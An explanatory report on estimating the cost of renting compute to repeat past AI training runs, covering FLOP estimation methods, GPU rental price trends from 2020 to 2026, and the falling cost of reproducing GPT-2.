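# What It Would Cost to Rent the Compute of Past AI Training Runs, 2019 to 2026

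## How the cost of a rerun is calculated

Training an AI model is mostly arithmetic. A developer feeds examples to a network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a language model, the examples are text cut into small pieces called tokens. After each batch of examples, a program adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts slightly better. Large models need so many of these steps that hundreds or thousands of processors work in parallel, often for weeks. These processors are usually GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. Developers buy GPUs or rent them from cloud providers, which charge by the GPU-hour, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour.

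The rerun cost of a past training run is what it would cost, at a stated date, to rent enough chips to repeat the run's compute once. It is calculated by working out how many GPU-hours the same arithmetic would take at that date and multiplying by the rental price per GPU-hour. The result gives a rough idea of how much more affordable it has become to train a model that only a few companies could once afford to train. This report covers the training runs of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The same method gives the cost of renting the amounts of compute specified in AI laws.

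### How much arithmetic a run took

Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train the final version of a system. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, counts that step as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers usually report speed. A paper that counts it as one will give half the compute for the same run.

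The compute used in a training run is fixed once the run is over, because it depends on the size of the network and how much data went through it. An outsider's estimate of it can still change if the developer published little. The cost of a rerun changes from year to year mainly because rental prices and the speed of the available chips change.

The most direct way to find the number is to count operations. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, Epoch AI gives a simple rule:

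training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens used twice in training count twice. The six FLOP per parameter per token come from two passes through the network. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so only their active parameters count.

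The rule is an approximation and can be rather inaccurate for small models. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of a 2017 transformer, the ancestor of today's language models, layer by layer and got about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. That model has 213 million parameters and saw 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is over a third too high. The gap arises because the rule counts the 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, which the program looks up without doing any arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, and the error mostly disappears.

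When the size of the model or the data is unknown, an estimator can multiply the GPU time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak the run achieved. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 GPU-days on V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, by the 86,400 seconds in a day and by an assumed share of 0.3, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A share of 0.4 would have given about 1.1 × 10^22. In *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, Epoch AI warns that GPU-time estimates are less certain for reasons like this, and it prefers to count operations where it has the details.

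The European Commission (2025) includes the same two methods, one based on hardware and one on architecture, in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It defines training compute more broadly than Epoch AI does. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include the compute used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, so the same model can have two defensible compute totals.

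Epoch AI gives each compute estimate a 90% confidence range. The range is a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models, 10 for those that need more guesswork, and about 31 for those that rest almost entirely on guesses about hardware and training time. Cost is proportional to compute, so an error in the compute estimate changes the dollar figure by the same factor.

### From operations to dollars

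The rest is division and multiplication:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The bracket therefore gives the FLOP one GPU performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that figure gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rent per GPU gives the cost in dollars. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same last step to estimate what leading models cost at cloud rates around the time they came out. If a developer has published its GPU-hours and the rerun uses the same chip, only that last step is needed.

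Peak speeds come from the manufacturer and are higher when the chip stores each number in fewer bits. The calculations here use 16-bit speeds throughout because 16-bit formats have long been the usual choice for training large models. NVIDIA's H100, which was introduced with support for 8-bit training (NVIDIA, 2022), has twice the peak speed in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a run that works well in 8-bit could in principle need half the GPU-hours.

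A bigger mistake is to use the speed NVIDIA advertises for sparse networks, in which many parameters are zero. Since the A100, NVIDIA has listed this speed as double the ordinary one. NVIDIA (2021) explains that developers can zero out some parameters without losing accuracy, but that this helps more readily with running a finished model than with training one. Ordinary training is dense, meaning the chip does all the arithmetic, so the formula should use the undoubled speed.

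For the V100, NVIDIA (2019) gives 125 trillion FLOP per second in the SXM2 version, which has fast links between GPUs, and 112 trillion for one of the plug-in cards. The A100 datasheet lists 312 trillion dense and 624 trillion sparse. For the H100, NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion with an asterisk. In an early H100 datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) notes that asterisked speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it, so the dense speed is about 989 trillion. For the B200, NVIDIA lists 36,000 trillion for a board of eight chips and again says to halve it, which gives 2,250 trillion per chip. The same page lists 32,000 trillion for a board of eight Rubin chips, NVIDIA's next generation. That figure is preliminary and already dense, so it works out to 4,000 trillion per chip.

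No training run reaches these peaks. NVIDIA bases the A100's figures on the boost clock, the higher speed at which a chip runs when power and temperature allow. Chips also spend part of a run waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at around 30–50%. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had earlier recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, though they were unsure which rate was best.

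As a simplification, this report assumes 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's range, for every chip and date. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend among the 22 models for which it had utilisation estimates. If that trend is real, a flat 40% slightly understates the cost of reruns at early dates and overstates it at late dates, so any calculated fall in cost is somewhat smaller than the true one.

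| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP per second) | FLOP per GPU-hour at 40% utilisation | GPU-hours for 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 1.80 × 10^17 | 5,560 |
| A100 | 312 | 4.49 × 10^17 | 2,230 |
| H100 | 989 | 1.42 × 10^18 | 702 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 3.24 × 10^18 | 309 |

An H100 does as much computation in one hour as a V100 does in nearly eight. Repeating the 2017 transformer's training run, which used 7 × 10^18 FLOP, would take about five H100-hours.

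### A worked example

Training a hypothetical model with 5 billion parameters on 333 billion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP (6 × 5 billion × 333 billion). An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 396 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 per hour, so the run needs 7,020 GPU-hours. Sixty-four H100s would finish in about four and a half days. At a hypothetical rent of $2.00 per GPU-hour, the rerun would cost about $14,000.

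The formula gives the same cost for 64 GPUs running for 110 hours as for 640 GPUs running for 11 hours. In practice, a larger cluster tends to lose more time to communication between GPUs, and a provider may not have 640 GPUs available at the posted price.

The same run takes 22,300 A100-hours or 3,090 B200-hours. Whether switching chips saves money depends on the ratio of their rents. If an H100 rents for $2.00 an hour, the run would be cheaper on A100s only if they rented for less than $0.63 an hour, and on B200s only if they rented for less than $4.55. So the chip with the lowest hourly rent may not give the lowest rerun cost, and a new chip can lower the cost even if rents for existing chips don't fall.

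At 30% utilisation, the run needs 9,360 H100-hours and costs $18,700, a third more than at 40%. At 50%, it needs 5,620 hours and costs $11,200, a fifth less than at 40%. The two costs differ by a factor of 1.7, which is modest next to the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows even for well-documented compute. Using the sparse peak by mistake would give $7,000, well below the cost at any plausible utilisation.

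This uncertainty affects comparisons across time less than it affects single figures. If utilisation is the same at both dates, it cancels out, so a cost that halves at 40% utilisation also halves at 30%.

The assumed utilization doesn't cancel out when the compute figure was itself estimated from GPU time at a different rate. The iGPT-L run took 2,500 V100-days, or 60,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP assumes 30% utilization. At 40%, the formula converts that estimate to 45,000 GPU-hours on the same chip. The difference comes only from the change in assumed utilization. Where a developer has reported its GPU-hours, those are the better guide to the cost on the chip it used.

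### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful final run. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues estimate that, with these included, a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. They based this range on evidence about the language models GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM and about Meta's computing infrastructure. For the invented $14,000 run, compute for the whole project would cost $17,000 to $56,000. Someone who repeats a known recipe could skip most of the experiments, though probably not all of the failures.

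The formula also leaves out staff. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), research and development staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the development cost. Both their totals and the formula exclude the cost of acquiring training data. The formula also excludes the cost of storing the data and the saved copies of the model, but the rent normally includes electricity.

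Rerun costs can also err in the other direction, overstating what the original developer spent, because the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates from cloud prices were on average about twice as high as estimates of amortised cost plus energy. Amortised cost is the part of owned hardware's value that a run uses up. A rerun cost is therefore a poor estimate of the developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an earlier study that also covered only final runs, cautions that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

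### The same compute or the same capability

Rerun cost is a fixed-compute cost, meaning the cost of performing the same number of FLOP as the past run. The fixed-capability cost, which is often more interesting, is the cost of training a model that performs as well as the old one by any method. The two differ because training methods improve. Suppose that five years after our invented run, better data and a better network design give the same test scores with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If GPU rental prices and chips have not changed, the rerun cost is still $14,000, but the fixed-capability cost has fallen to $3,500.

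When Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown compute from its test scores, it has to account for differences in algorithmic efficiency (roughly, performance for a given amount of compute). For leading language models of 2024, it compared only models whose efficiency was similar to or better than that of Meta's Llama 3 family. Without a restriction like this, it would overestimate the compute of an efficient recent model by matching it to an older, less efficient one with the same scores.

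If the data and recipe are available, repeating the old run will match the old model, so the rerun cost is roughly a ceiling on the compute cost of matching it. The minimum may be far lower. When methods have also improved, a fall in rerun cost understates how much easier the old capability has become to reach. But holding compute fixed avoids having to judge which models are equally good.

### Nominal and inflation-adjusted dollars

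A nominal price is the amount a provider charged at the time. An inflation-adjusted, or real, price restates that amount in the dollars of a chosen year. Cottier and colleagues, for example, chart the cost of acquiring hardware in 2023 dollars. If general prices rose by 25% between two dates, a GPU-hour that rented for $2.00 on the first date cost $2.50 in the second date's dollars. If it still rented for $2.00 on the second date, its nominal price was unchanged but its real price had fallen by 20%. During inflation, nominal prices therefore understate real falls in cost and overstate real rises.

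Dollar figures here are nominal unless stated otherwise, so that they match the price lists and invoices they come from.

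## What an hour of GPU time has cost, 2020 to 2026

The rent per GPU-hour changes faster than any other part of a rerun cost, and it depends on the seller and the terms. In October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour by one measure of completed rentals and $5.97 an hour in a reserved block from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Using the higher price instead of the lower one multiplies a rerun cost by 2.2, a bigger difference than the whole plausible range of utilisation makes.

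### Why one chip has several prices

An on-demand price is the hourly rate a provider posts for a GPU that customers can rent without commitment. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, providers usually keep this rate fixed, cutting it if too many GPUs stand idle and raising it if all of them are rented. Posted prices therefore stay flat for long periods and then jump, and in between, changes in demand affect only the number of free GPUs. Sometimes none are free, and new customers cannot rent at the posted price.

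A contract price is the hourly rate for a fixed term, often a year or more, and buyers and providers usually negotiate it in private. Most of the rental market consists of contracts of at least six months. Contract rates tend to be lower than on-demand rates because the provider gets a guaranteed income and often part of the money in advance. In December 2025, the middle half of on-demand prices for an H100 ran from $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, and the middle half of one-year contract prices ran from $1.45 to $2.00, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

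Very large contracts don't always carry this discount. Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. That works out to about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price at the time. He argues that AI labs pay extra for scale and security. Tunguz, in *How Large is the AI Circle?*, infers a negotiated price of $5.27 per GPU-hour from SpaceX's share-sale filing, when the spot price of a B200 was $8.77. It seems hard to say whether very large buyers generally pay more or less than small ones.

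A spot price is the current rate for unused capacity. Spot rentals are often cheaper because the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. This is a drawback for training because a run that loses some of its GPUs has to restart from its last saved copy. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily US price assessments for four NVIDIA chips in late 2026, assesses interruptible and on-demand rentals separately.

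A transaction price is what a customer paid for a completed rental. The start-up Ornn publishes an index based on transaction prices rather than list prices, according to *Investing in Ornn*, an announcement by a16z crypto, one of its investors.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, the newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, was $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026. In the same week, the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers was $3.53, or 29% more. Part of the gap probably comes from discounts and from customers choosing the cheaper offers. Part also comes from differences in method, because the index gives more weight to high-volume rentals and adjusts unusually large deviations, while the advertised median came from listings logged before the week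 was over. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two amounts directly.

Even two measures based on real deals can differ. Ornn's H100 index was $3.28 an hour on 7 September. The index that EconoTimes reports rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, so it must have been about $2.62 in mid-September. Either rents fell by a fifth in little more than a week or the two indexes cover different rentals.

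A trend must therefore compare prices of one type, preferably from one provider or index. The price of an H100-hour on a one-year contract fell by 44%, from a midpoint of about $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Starting instead from the $4.76 that CoreWeave, a neocloud, charged in April 2023 would exaggerate the fall to 64%. The median on-demand price rose by 33% in the year to November 2026, when it reached $3.98. Measuring that rise from the $1.70 contract price would exaggerate it to 134%.

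An index that mixes types of prices can hide a trend. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 combines prices from clouds of all sizes with contract surveys, giving the largest clouds more weight. It fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose 38%.

### The fall, 2023 to 2025

When the H100 reached the cloud market in early 2023, supply fell far short of demand. *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023), by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), repeats a claim that demand for compute exceeded supply by a factor of ten. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA H100 Compared to A100 for Training GPT Large Language Models* (2023) gives CoreWeave's hourly rates at the time as $4.76 for an H100 and $2.21 for an A100.

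Training could still cost less on the H100 than on the A100. The start-up MosaicML trained GPT-style models of several sizes on both chips and found the H100 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast. At 2.2 times the A100's rent, training on the H100 cost the same in the slowest case and about a third less in the fastest. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, so the assumption of equal utilisation implies a speedup near the top of MosaicML's range.

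Some buyers paid much more than CoreWeave's rate. Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that H100s rented for over $8 an hour at the height of the shortage. By the start of 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. That August, a customer could pay between $1 and $2 per GPU-hour by bidding at auction for a small cluster for a few days or weeks.

Cheah runs a company that rents GPUs to serve open models, so he knew the market well but also had a financial stake in it. He traces the glut to several causes. During the shortage, start-ups had signed contracts for three to five years at $4 or more an hour. Many then found it cheaper to fine-tune an open model such as Llama 3 than to train their own, and resold the hours they no longer needed. Chips delayed in 2023 arrived all at once. Meanwhile, the biggest developers were leaving rented clusters and building their own.

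SemiAnalysis' contract series shows a gentler decline than Cheah's spot anecdotes:

| Period | One-year H100 contract, middle half of prices |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

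Contract prices were lowest in October 2025, with a midpoint of $1.70 an hour. Cheah had estimated that a provider buying a new H100 would lose money at less than $1.65 an hour, assuming $50,000 to buy and install each chip and a five-year life. If that is about right, contract prices had fallen almost too low to justify buying more H100s to rent out. Owners of existing chips could still accept less, because they had already spent the money.

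By then, the fall in rents showed signs of ending. In November 2025, a16z's *Charts of the Week* noted that H100 and A100 rents had dropped over the spring and summer but seemed to have stabilised. CoreWeave reported that its H100 customers were renewing contracts at only 5% below the original value.

### The rise of 2026

The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to keep falling as the Blackwell chips arrived, since these do more computation per dollar. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand rising while supply was delayed.

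On the demand side, it gives most weight to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call a model at each one. Its main example is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in one quarter. Image and video generators such as Nano Banana and Seedance also added to demand, as did the growing use of open models. Nearly all of this demand is for running finished models, but anyone who wants to repeat an old training run has to compete for the same chips.

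The supply shortage began with rising memory prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, so some cloud operators expected too little profit from planned clusters and postponed or dropped them. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. By March, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s or B200s on any terms, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

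When contracts for older chips ran out, AI labs renewed them, so the chips did not return to the market. Some holders of H100 contracts renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis also says that when providers see prices rising, they rush to buy hardware, which makes it scarcer. The firm sells pricing data and helps labs find GPUs to rent, so it has some commercial interest in reporting a shortage. But the price direction it reports fits the other price series, none of which shows a lower H100 rent in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year.

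The series disagree more about timing. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows Ornn's data, puts the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April. He claims that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. That doesn't seem to fit this episode, because the H100 contract price started rising in late 2025, while spot prices were still falling towards a low in February or March. SemiAnalysis says that posted prices also often move only after contract prices do.

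The $2.31 may also be too low. It dates from a month when SemiAnalysis could hardly find a B200 and some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spare ones at AWS. The Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), citing the data company Silicon Data, puts the B200 at just under $5 in January and $5.50–5.80 in August. That is a rise of about 15%, while Ornn's index more than doubled between March and late April alone. A few cheap trades may have pulled Ornn's index down in March. Tunguz notes that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025.

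Ornn's H100 index has also been volatile. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May that the index had risen 63% in a month. It later rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The same report gives $6.75 for the B200 and suggests that companies unable to get the newest chips were turning to H100s. With swings this large, an average over a month or more would be a better basis for estimating a rerun's cost than one day's reading.

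Press reports also differ on how much Ornn's index rose over the whole year, though all of them rely on a post by a16z. Asianet Newsable reported that the H100 was up 35% since January, the H200 (an H100 with more memory) up 160% and the B200 up 120%. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 54% for the H100, 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100.

The post probably explains the difference. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, compares rents with January prices and finds that every chip in the series had become more expensive. The post also compares rents with a hypothetical price that falls in a straight line to zero over six years, and finds them 9% to 143% above that line. Those are exactly the lowest and highest figures in the Russian report, which seems to have mistaken the gap above the line for the rise since January. So 35% is the better figure for the H100's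 rise up to late October. Sternstein adds that H100 and A100 rents had spent more time below the line than above it.

Posted prices caught up in the autumn. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Nebius, another neocloud, would raise its hourly on-demand rates on 1 October from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) notes that AWS raised the price of its reserved blocks from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October. The median on-demand price of an H100 reached $3.98 in November.

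Prices first clearly fell in late November, at least for the newest chips. The US government had just said that shipments of advanced chips to four South-east Asian countries would need its permission, and that it would soon act against data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese firms. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) describes providers in Asia trying to resell the capacity to American customers. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, was at $7.19 an hour in an index from the start-up Liquid Compute, down from $7.72 at the end of October but still 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

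Contract customers were still facing higher prices at the beginning of December. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* quotes an executive at Neysa, a cloud provider in Mumbai, who said that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50–70%. Two years earlier, most of his clients had wanted contracts of 6 to 12 months, but some were now signing for at least three years to protect themselves against further increases. This is one provider's experience in one country. However, one-year contracts signed when prices were near their low in late 2025 would come up for renewal at about this time, so increases of that size are plausible elsewhere.

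### Dollars per 10^21 FLOP

To make the chips comparable, the fifth column below multiplies each chip's hourly rent by the hours it needs for 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The earliest price is the three-year reserved rate that Lambda, a GPU cloud company, used in 2020 to estimate the cost of training GPT-3.

| Date | Chip | Type of price | Per GPU-hour | Per 10^21 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
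| 2020 | V100 | Three-year reserved | $1.50 | $8,330 | Lambda |
| April 2023 | A100 | Posted, CoreWeave | $2.21 | $4,920 | TechPowerUp |
| April 2023 | H100 | Posted, CoreWeave | $4.76 | $3,340 | TechPowerUp |
| First half of 2023 | H100 | One-year contract | $2.70–3.40 | $1,900–2,390 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $1,190 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $1,650 | SemiAnalysis |
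| Early March 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $2.31 | $713 | Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $4.95 | $1,530 | Tunguz |
| 7 September 2026 | H100 | Ornn index | $3.28 | $2,300 | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $6.75 | $2,080 | 정 |
| October 2026 | H100 | On-demand, Nebius | $4.50 | $3,160 | Asianet Newsable |
| October 2026 | B200 | On-demand, Nebius | $8.50 | $2,620 | Asianet Newsable |
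| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $1,920 | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | H100 | Advertised on-demand, median | $3.53 | $2,480 | EconoTimes |
| 20 October 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $8.77 | $2,710 | Tunguz |
| November 2026 | H100 | On-demand, median | $3.98 | $2,790 | Provider listings |
| November 2026 | V100 | On-demand | $0.99–1.46 | $5,500–8,110 | Provider listings |

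On one-year H100 contracts, the cost of 10^21 FLOP fell from about $2,140 in the first half of 2023 to $1,190 in October 2025, then rose to $1,650 by March 2026. The lowest cost in the table is $713, for the B200 in early March, but for the reasons above, a customer wanting a whole cluster may not have been able to get that price. Seven months later, Ornn's index was 3.8 times as high.

A B200 does 2.3 times as much computation per hour as an H100, but its higher rental price offsets most of that advantage. On 7 September it rented for 2.1 times as much, so the same computation cost about 10% less. At Nebius's October rates, it cost 17% less.

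### Why old chips don't keep getting cheaper

The V100 came out in 2017, but its rental price has fallen surprisingly little since 2020. Listings in November 2026 ran from $0.99 to $1.46 an hour, and the top of that range is 3% below Lambda's 2020 rate. The fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. Lambda's rate also required a long commitment, and on-demand V100s probably cost more at the time.

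At these rents, the V100 is a bad choice for training. To match the cost per operation of an H100 at $3.98 an hour, a V100 would have to rent for about $0.50, and the cheapest listing was twice that. People who still rent V100s presumably have other reasons, such as a small job that doesn't need a faster chip or old software they would rather not change. Providers have to pay for power and space however slow the chip is, which limits how low the price can go.

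Large clouds tend to withdraw an old chip rather than keep cutting its price. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Microsoft Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after its launch, and that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an older chip, in September 2026. The chips still worked, but NVIDIA had dropped the V100's generation from the new version of its programming software in August 2025. Today's V100 listings come from the providers that have kept it.

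The long-run fall in the cost of computation has therefore come mainly from switching to newer chips. Between Lambda's V100 rate in 2020 and the median H100 rate in November 2026, the rent per hour rose by a factor of 2.7 and the computation per hour by a factor of 7.9, so the cost per FLOP fell by about two-thirds. The V100 rate was reserved and the H100 rate on-demand, so this comparison probably understates the fall. For someone who kept renting V100s, the cost would have fallen by at most a third, and perhaps hardly at all.

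## GPT-2: reruns that people have paid for

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, few enough that one person can now train a model of similar quality in a few hours on rented chips. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has done this several times and published the costs.

Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he reproduced the model for $672, by renting a machine with eight H100s for 24 hours at $28 an hour (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). In January 2026 he needed 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which cost about $73. Karpathy describes the drop from the original cost as 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

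These amounts are training time multiplied by a rental rate, and Karpathy may not have paid all of them himself. He thanks Lambda in *nanochat* (2025), the code behind the January run, for the compute he used to develop the project.

The January model also matches GPT-2 with far less computation than OpenAI used, so the 600-fold fall is in the cost of reaching GPT-2's level of performance. The cost of repeating OpenAI's own computation has probably fallen only 6- to 25-fold.

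### What OpenAI's run cost in 2019

Karpathy multiplies 32 chips by 168 hours (one week) by $8 an hour, which gives $43,008. The chips were TPU v3s, which Google designs for AI and rents out through its cloud. But $8 was the hourly price of a board, and each board had four chips and eight cores, as TechTarget reported. If OpenAI had used 32 chips, it would have needed only eight boards, and the week would have cost $10,752.

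The total still seems right, because the mistake is probably in the word "chips". Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) cites a report by The Register that OpenAI used 256 TPU v3 cores for $256 an hour. That many cores make up 32 boards, or 128 chips. The *GPT-2 XL* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also lists 32 chips and 168 hours. It credits both numbers to a Reddit post by one of GPT-2's authors, who presumably meant boards. OpenAI did not announce how long the training took, so the 168-hour figure depends on this one post.

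Other people confused the units at the time. In sharemywin's *Ask HN*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one quoted estimate treats the 256 cores as 256 boards, which gives $2,048 an hour, or $344,000 for the week. A second quoted comment corrects the count to 32 boards, which gives $43,000 for the week. Synced found a similar error in a widely shared estimate of $245,000 for XLNet, another language model. The correct price for 512 chips was $61,440.

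The $43,000 is what GPT-2's core-hours would have cost at the posted rate, and OpenAI may have paid a different amount. Customers could rent TPUs only individually until May 2019, when Google introduced GPT-2-sized groups of linked boards to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new Cloud TPU Pods offer an on-demand AI supercomputer* (2019). OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February, so it must have had a private arrangement or used its boards in some other way.

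Discounts could have made the run much cheaper. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* lists a price of $32 an hour for 32 cores, with 37% off for a one-year commitment and 55% off for three years. Those discounts would bring OpenAI's week of training down to $27,100 or $19,400. Grover-Mega's developers reported paying $0.30 per core-hour. They spent $25,000 on two weeks of training for a model of the same size, in the same year. At their rate, OpenAI's week would have cost $12,900.

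*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), from the company AI21 Labs, gives a higher estimate of about $80,000, at list price, for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model once. That was for a different kind of language model, so the estimate is about as close to Karpathy's $43,000 as one could expect. Training two configurations ten times each raised the cost to $1.6 million. Karpathy's figure, like his later ones, leaves out such experiments.

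*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how its author, a computer science student in Munich, trained his own version of the model in 2019. He paid nothing because Google lent him the TPUs through a research programme. At one point he could use 512 TPU v3 cores, which would have cost $512 an hour at the posted rate.

### From $672 to $73

Karpathy used the same kind of machine in 2024 and 2026, so the fall in cost can be split into fewer GPU-hours and a lower price per hour. GPU-hours fell from 192 to 24.3, a factor of 7.9. The price per GPU-hour fell from $3.50 to about $3.00, a factor of 1.17. Multiplying the two gives the total fall, a factor of 9.2. At the 2024 price, the January run would have cost $85.

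The intermediate and later runs show the same pattern. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that, in October 2025, about 12 hours of training was enough to slightly outperform GPT-2. Apidog lists the records after January, down to 1.65 hours. That entry, dated 14 March, was still the latest when RepoPilot summarised the project in June 2026. The table gives the cost of each run at the rent Karpathy used and at $3.98, the median on-demand rent in November 2026.

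| Date | Hours on eight H100s | GPU-hours | Rent at the time | Cost at the time | Cost at $3.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 24 | 192 | $3.50 | $672 | $764 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 96 | $3.00 | $288 | $382 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | 24.3 | $3.00 | $73 | $97 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | 16.2 | $3.00 | $48 | $64 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 | 13.2 | $3.00 | $40 | $53 |

A training run can take fewer GPU-hours because it uses the chips more fully or needs fewer FLOP. The January run took 10,949 seconds and 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, according to project documentation on Mintlify, so it reached 50% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak. If better utilisation alone explained the factor of 7.9, the 2024 run would have reached only about 6%. That is hard to believe, so most of the saving must have come from needing fewer FLOP.

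Karpathy took many of the improvements from modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. It cautions that the list contains only ideas that worked, and that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may help one with over 100 billion much less. The factor of 7.9 is therefore a poor guide to how far the cost of matching a larger model such as GPT-3 has fallen.

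Some of the later reductions in training time are easier to trace. Switching to a different training dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, coincided with a fall from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Training time fell only 4% after an earlier switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, though Karpathy changed the size of the model at the same time. The last two records cut the time by another 18%, using changes found by an AI agent that Karpathy had set to work on the training code.

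### What counts as matching GPT-2

In nanochat, Karpathy compares models with GPT-2 using a score called CORE, which combines results on 22 tests, including multiple-choice questions on school science and academic subjects. The original GPT-2 scores 0.256525, and a run succeeds if its model scores higher. The project times only the training, on a machine with eight H100s. Its rules also require changes to work for models of other sizes, which discourages tricks that help only at one size.

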